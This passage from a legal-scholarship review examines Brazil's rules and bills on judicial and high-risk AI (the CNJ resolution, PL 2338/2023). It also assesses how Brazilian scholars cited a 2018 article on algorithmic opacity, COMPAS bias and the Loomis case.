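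The boundary between these categories depends on what the judge really does. A program that drafts a ruling on the merits is low risk if the judge directs it and checks the draft. If the judge only signs the draft, the program has in effect applied the law to the facts, which is a high-risk use. An outsider who has only the signed ruling cannot tell whether the judge checked the draft. The resolution lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative artificial intelligence (programs that produce text or other content) helped to write it. The court's internal system must record the use, which helps auditors but not necessarily the losing party.

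The resolution also defines explainability as a clear understanding, whenever technically possible, of how a system reaches its "decisions". The qualification matters because researchers still cannot fully explain the answers of the large neural networks behind generative programs. The 2018 article's standard has no such exception, so a court that applied it strictly would have to do without these programs or limit them to tasks where the judge can supply the reasons independently.

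### Bill 2338/2023

The CNJ's rules do not bind banks, employers or the police, and the LGPD covers only part of what they do with algorithms. Bill (PL) 2338/2023 would set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, based on a draft by a Senate-appointed commission of legal experts. The commission had asked the public about oversight and a regulator, among other subjects. *A Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Neves, 2022) presents a contribution to the commission by law students in São Paulo on transparency, responsibility and a regulatory agency.

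The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. Its version would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to have a "decision, recommendation or prediction" explained and to contest it. That wording covers algorithm-informed decisions, which Article 20 of the LGPD mostly leaves out. People would also have a right to human review, though this would take into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The explanation would have to be intelligible, but companies could still invoke trade secrecy. The bill addresses more of the article's concerns than the LGPD does, but leaves regulators and courts to settle the conflict over secrecy.

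Under the bill, systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law would count as high risk where they threaten individual liberties. It would ban systems that use personality traits or past behaviour to assess someone's risk of committing a crime or reoffending. Unlike the CNJ's ban, this one would extend beyond the courts. It could therefore also prevent a prison service from using a program like COMPAS to plan supervision, a use closer to the program's original purpose.

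Kalil (2026), in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*, a study of the disputes over the bill, argues that categories such as risk and transparency are political as well as technical, because they determine what the law regulates and who is responsible for harm. For example, evidence about accuracy can help lawmakers choose between banning reoffending scores and classifying them as high risk, but lawmakers must also decide whether it is acceptable to hold a forecast against a defendant.

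The Senate's version would put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating oversight with the regulators of individual industries. This would give Brazil a central regulator and risk categories, as Tutt wanted for the United States. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess the systems' effects, and the authority could penalise violations. But developers would not generally need the authority's approval before putting a system on the market, a requirement that was the core of Tutt's proposal.

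The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In June the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, said that the chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Aguinaldo Ribeiro was the deputy responsible for the draft (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections and that companies faced a regulatory vacuum. "Vacuum" is too strong because the LGPD still applied, but companies did not know which further duties to expect.

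On October 1, Senado Notícias described the bill as still under discussion in the chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). No news of a vote had appeared by early December. Around that time, the chamber passed a separate competition bill covering large technology companies. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, reports that it would stop large platforms from favouring their own products and that it goes next to the Senate.

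Congress is also considering a separate bill on consumers' rights regarding artificial intelligence. A committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill could restore the right to human review of automated decisions, which the LGPD lost in 2018. It also includes transparency duties and audits to combat discrimination. Because it is a consumer measure, it would help someone refused a bank loan more than a defendant awaiting sentence.

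## How Brazilian legal scholars have used the article

At least three Brazilian works by other scholars cite "Arbitrium ex machina", as does Ferrari's own 2019 paper. Ribeiro cites it on the risks of artificial intelligence, then argues that courts can still benefit from imperfect programs. Engelmann and Fröhlich (2020), in *Inteligência artificial aplicada à decisão judicial*, quote it on opacity. Reichelt (2021), in *Inteligência artificial e direitos fundamentais processuais no âmbito cível*, cites it in two footnotes about bias. None of the three works examines the article's argument at length, and three are too few to measure its influence.

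The two works on court procedure also take their basic definitions from sources other than the article. Engelmann and Fröhlich define an algorithm using a Guardian article, and Reichelt explains artificial intelligence using a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

### Opacity and the judge's reasons

Brazil's courts had 80.1 million cases pending at the end of 2017. Engelmann and Fröhlich ask how judges could use artificial intelligence to work through them faster without weakening the parties' rights. They propose four constitutional principles as limits: due process, reasoned decisions, equal treatment of the parties, and transparency. They cite the 2018 article in discussing transparency, the principle they think raises the most questions.

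In the quoted passage, Ferrari, Becker and Wolkart call opacity "a second fundamental problem" of machine learning. "Second" probably refers to the order of discussion, since Ferrari reports that they considered opacity the most serious concern. They also write that a learning algorithm changes its own structure while it operates, a claim Ferrari repeated in 2019.

Engelmann and Fröhlich repeat the claim without noting that many programs stop learning before anyone uses them. The difference matters on appeal, because the version that assessed the case may no longer exist if the program has kept learning and nobody saved a copy.

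Engelmann and Fröhlich also cite *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, a 2018 paper by Joshua Kroll, for the common view of algorithms as black boxes. Kroll wrote the paper to dispute that view, arguing that people can understand algorithms because they are designed for a purpose, through choices that others can examine. Engelmann and Fröhlich then turn to "Arbitrium ex machina" without addressing his objection.

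They respond to opacity by arguing that someone must be able to audit how a program reached its result. They quote a lecture by the law professor Juarez Freitas, who said that people have a right to see every logical step and every predictor behind a decision based on artificial intelligence. Freitas would not accept a program too complex for anyone to trace its steps afterwards.

Freitas's test is stricter than the 2018 article's standard. Suppose a program can show that a defendant's score would have been five instead of eight without two earlier arrests. That meets the article's standard because it explains how particular inputs influenced the score, but it could fail Freitas's test because it may not reveal every step. Taken literally, Freitas's test would keep large neural networks out of judicial decisions.

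Engelmann and Fröhlich look for a legal basis for explanations in the European Union's data protection regulation and in Brazil's LGPD. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman thought the European rules could give people a right to have a particular decision explained, but Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi found only a right to limited information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. On the narrower reading, a bank might only have to tell a refused applicant that its program considers income, debts and payment history. On the broader one, it would have to say that a missed payment in March had been decisive. Engelmann and Fröhlich do not choose between these readings, although only the broader one would meet the 2018 article's standard.

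Their principle of reasoned decisions requires the judge to give reasons that reflect the judge's own understanding, even when a program drafts the ruling in an easy case. But Article 20 of the LGPD does not cover such a ruling, because a judge has made it. The losing party could still demand the judge's reasons, though these might not reveal how the program reached its recommendation or how much it influenced the judge.

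In a 2020 book chapter, Ferrari and Becker offered a different basis for a right to explanation, the adversarial principle, which entitles each party to try to influence the judge's decision. A party who cannot find out what produced a recommendation has little chance of arguing against it. Some later Brazilian work on opacity in the courts cites this chapter instead of the 2018 article.

Equal treatment is easier to secure with an opaque program. Engelmann and Fröhlich want parties to be able to check that the court used the same procedure for them as for everyone else in an identical situation. The cryptographic tools that Ferrari borrowed from Kroll and colleagues could prove this even if nobody could read the program's rule.

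In *Softwares de tomada de decisão e poder público*, which does not cite the 2018 article, Mourão and Oliveira recommend open-source code. They contrast COMPAS with Serenata de Amor, a Brazilian program that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of Congress and whose code anyone can read. In their view, open code lets the people affected by a decision see which variables and criteria the program uses.

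That is true of a programmed algorithm, but for learning algorithms the proposal is open to Ferrari's objection to relying on source code. The proposal would work better if developers also had to publish the learned values and, where privacy allows, the training data.

### Bias and the impartial judge

Reichelt asks what would happen to the parties' rights in civil cases if programs acted as lawyers or judges. He cites the 2018 article in two footnotes. One lists it among works on the criticism of COMPAS. The other cites it for the statement that "algorithms are not neutral" and gives the page as 549. The article begins on page 635, so he may have meant 649.

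The argument around these footnotes is Reichelt's own. He concludes that the higher scores COMPAS gave Black defendants do not, in principle, violate the right to an impartial judge. In his view, partiality involves a preference or prejudice regarding a party, or some connection with the case. The program's errors came from the data it processed. He writes that skin colour must never count as a reason to consider someone dangerous, but that a judge can decide wrongly without being partial. For example, a judge who misreads a contract because of a bad translation has not taken sides.

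The distinction affects what a party can do. A party who doubts a judge's impartiality can ask for another judge, but this achieves little if the next judge uses the same program. A party who thinks the decision rests on an irrelevant factor can appeal, but must first find out that the factor influenced the decision. Reichelt's conclusion therefore makes opacity more important, although he cites the 2018 article only on bias.

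His account of the data is less convincing. He relies on the mathematician David Sumpter, who attributes the higher reoffending rate among Black defendants in Broward County to age. They tended to be younger when police arrested them, and younger people reoffend more often. Age may well explain part of the difference in reoffending, but it does not fully explain the difference in scores, which remained after ProPublica adjusted for age.

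Even if Reichelt is right about impartiality, a defendant could object to unequal treatment. Rios and Silva (2021), who do not cite the 2018 article, develop this objection for criminal cases. They distinguish direct discrimination, which is intentional, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral measure unintentionally harms a disadvantaged group. A score based on arrest records could discriminate indirectly even if its designers never considered race.

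They also describe what the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls a ratchet effect. If a program identifies people from a heavily policed group as dangerous, courts jail more of them. The group then has more records of imprisonment, and a program that learns from those records will rate people in the group as still more dangerous. The effect depends on developers feeding the new records back into the program, so the risk arises with continued use.

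Rios and Silva conclude that the Brazilian constitution rules out tools that predict crime. Besides bias and opacity, they argue, a statistical tool relies on correlations within a group and leaves out the defendant's own will, on which a future crime depends. If they are right, a tool's score would be unacceptable even with an explanation that met the 2018 article's standard. But their argument may also rule out predictions by judges, since a judge who predicts reoffending from a defendant's record also relies on experience of other people and cannot observe a future choice.

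Reichelt's point about neutrality also applies to programs that have nothing to do with race. He compares a program's design to a pair of glasses, because designers choose what information reaches the program and how to describe it. *A era da inteligência artificial* (Medina and Martins, 2020), published in the same journal, gives a more concrete legal example but does not cite the 2018 article. A program that proposes rulings by comparing a case with earlier ones in effect treats past decisions as the law, so if judges misread a statute, it will repeat their mistake. A program that applies the text of the statute would avoid this but might miss social or moral considerations that judges consider. The designer therefore has to choose an approach to law, even without wanting to favour anyone.

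### Errors about Loomis

The passages that cite the article do not repeat the errors in Ferrari's 2019 account of *Loomis*. Engelmann and Fröhlich quote text about machine learning in general, and Reichelt discusses COMPAS without retelling the case. Other Brazilian scholars learned about the case or the program elsewhere and made their own mistakes.

Mourão and Oliveira rely on the Harvard Law Review's comment and describe the charges and guilty pleas correctly. Loomis wanted a new sentencing hearing, but they write that he asked for *relaxamento de prisão*, which in Brazil means release from unlawful detention. They may have mistranslated "post-conviction relief", the American term for such a request. They also compare the presentence report to a Brazilian police inquiry, which gathers evidence before any trial. Like Ferrari's reference to release before trial, these mistakes place the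 dispute too early in the case.

Mourão and Oliveira also misstate the legal question. Loomis claimed a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but they describe it as a right to precise reasons for the conviction. This makes his claim sound like the duty to give reasons in Brazilian law. A Brazilian reader could conclude that the Wisconsin court had refused to make a judge explain a decision, when it required judges to state the other factors that supported the sentence.

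Rios and Silva base their account on a 2020 book by Silva. Like Ferrari, they present the case as a dispute over access to the formula, so two works can share this simplification without one having copied the other. They also attribute a long passage about secret risk scores to the US Supreme Court. The passage comes from a brief the federal government filed in May 2017, as shown by its references to a page of Loomis's petition and to questions that might deserve "this court's" attention in future. The justices gave no reasons for refusing the case.

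In that passage, the government argued that defendants have no right to see the whole formula if they can review the facts behind the score. But it accepted that a secret tool might violate due process if a court withheld those facts or used the score to set a presumptive prison term. These remarks would have been important guidance for other American judges if the Supreme Court had made them, but they were the government's view and bound no court.

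Medina and Martins introduce COMPAS without describing *Loomis* and take their figures directly from ProPublica. They present ProPublica's main false positive rates as the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated high risk, although those rates also count people rated medium risk. Their wording therefore overstates how often the program wrongly gave its highest rating, but understates the ratio of that error rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants.
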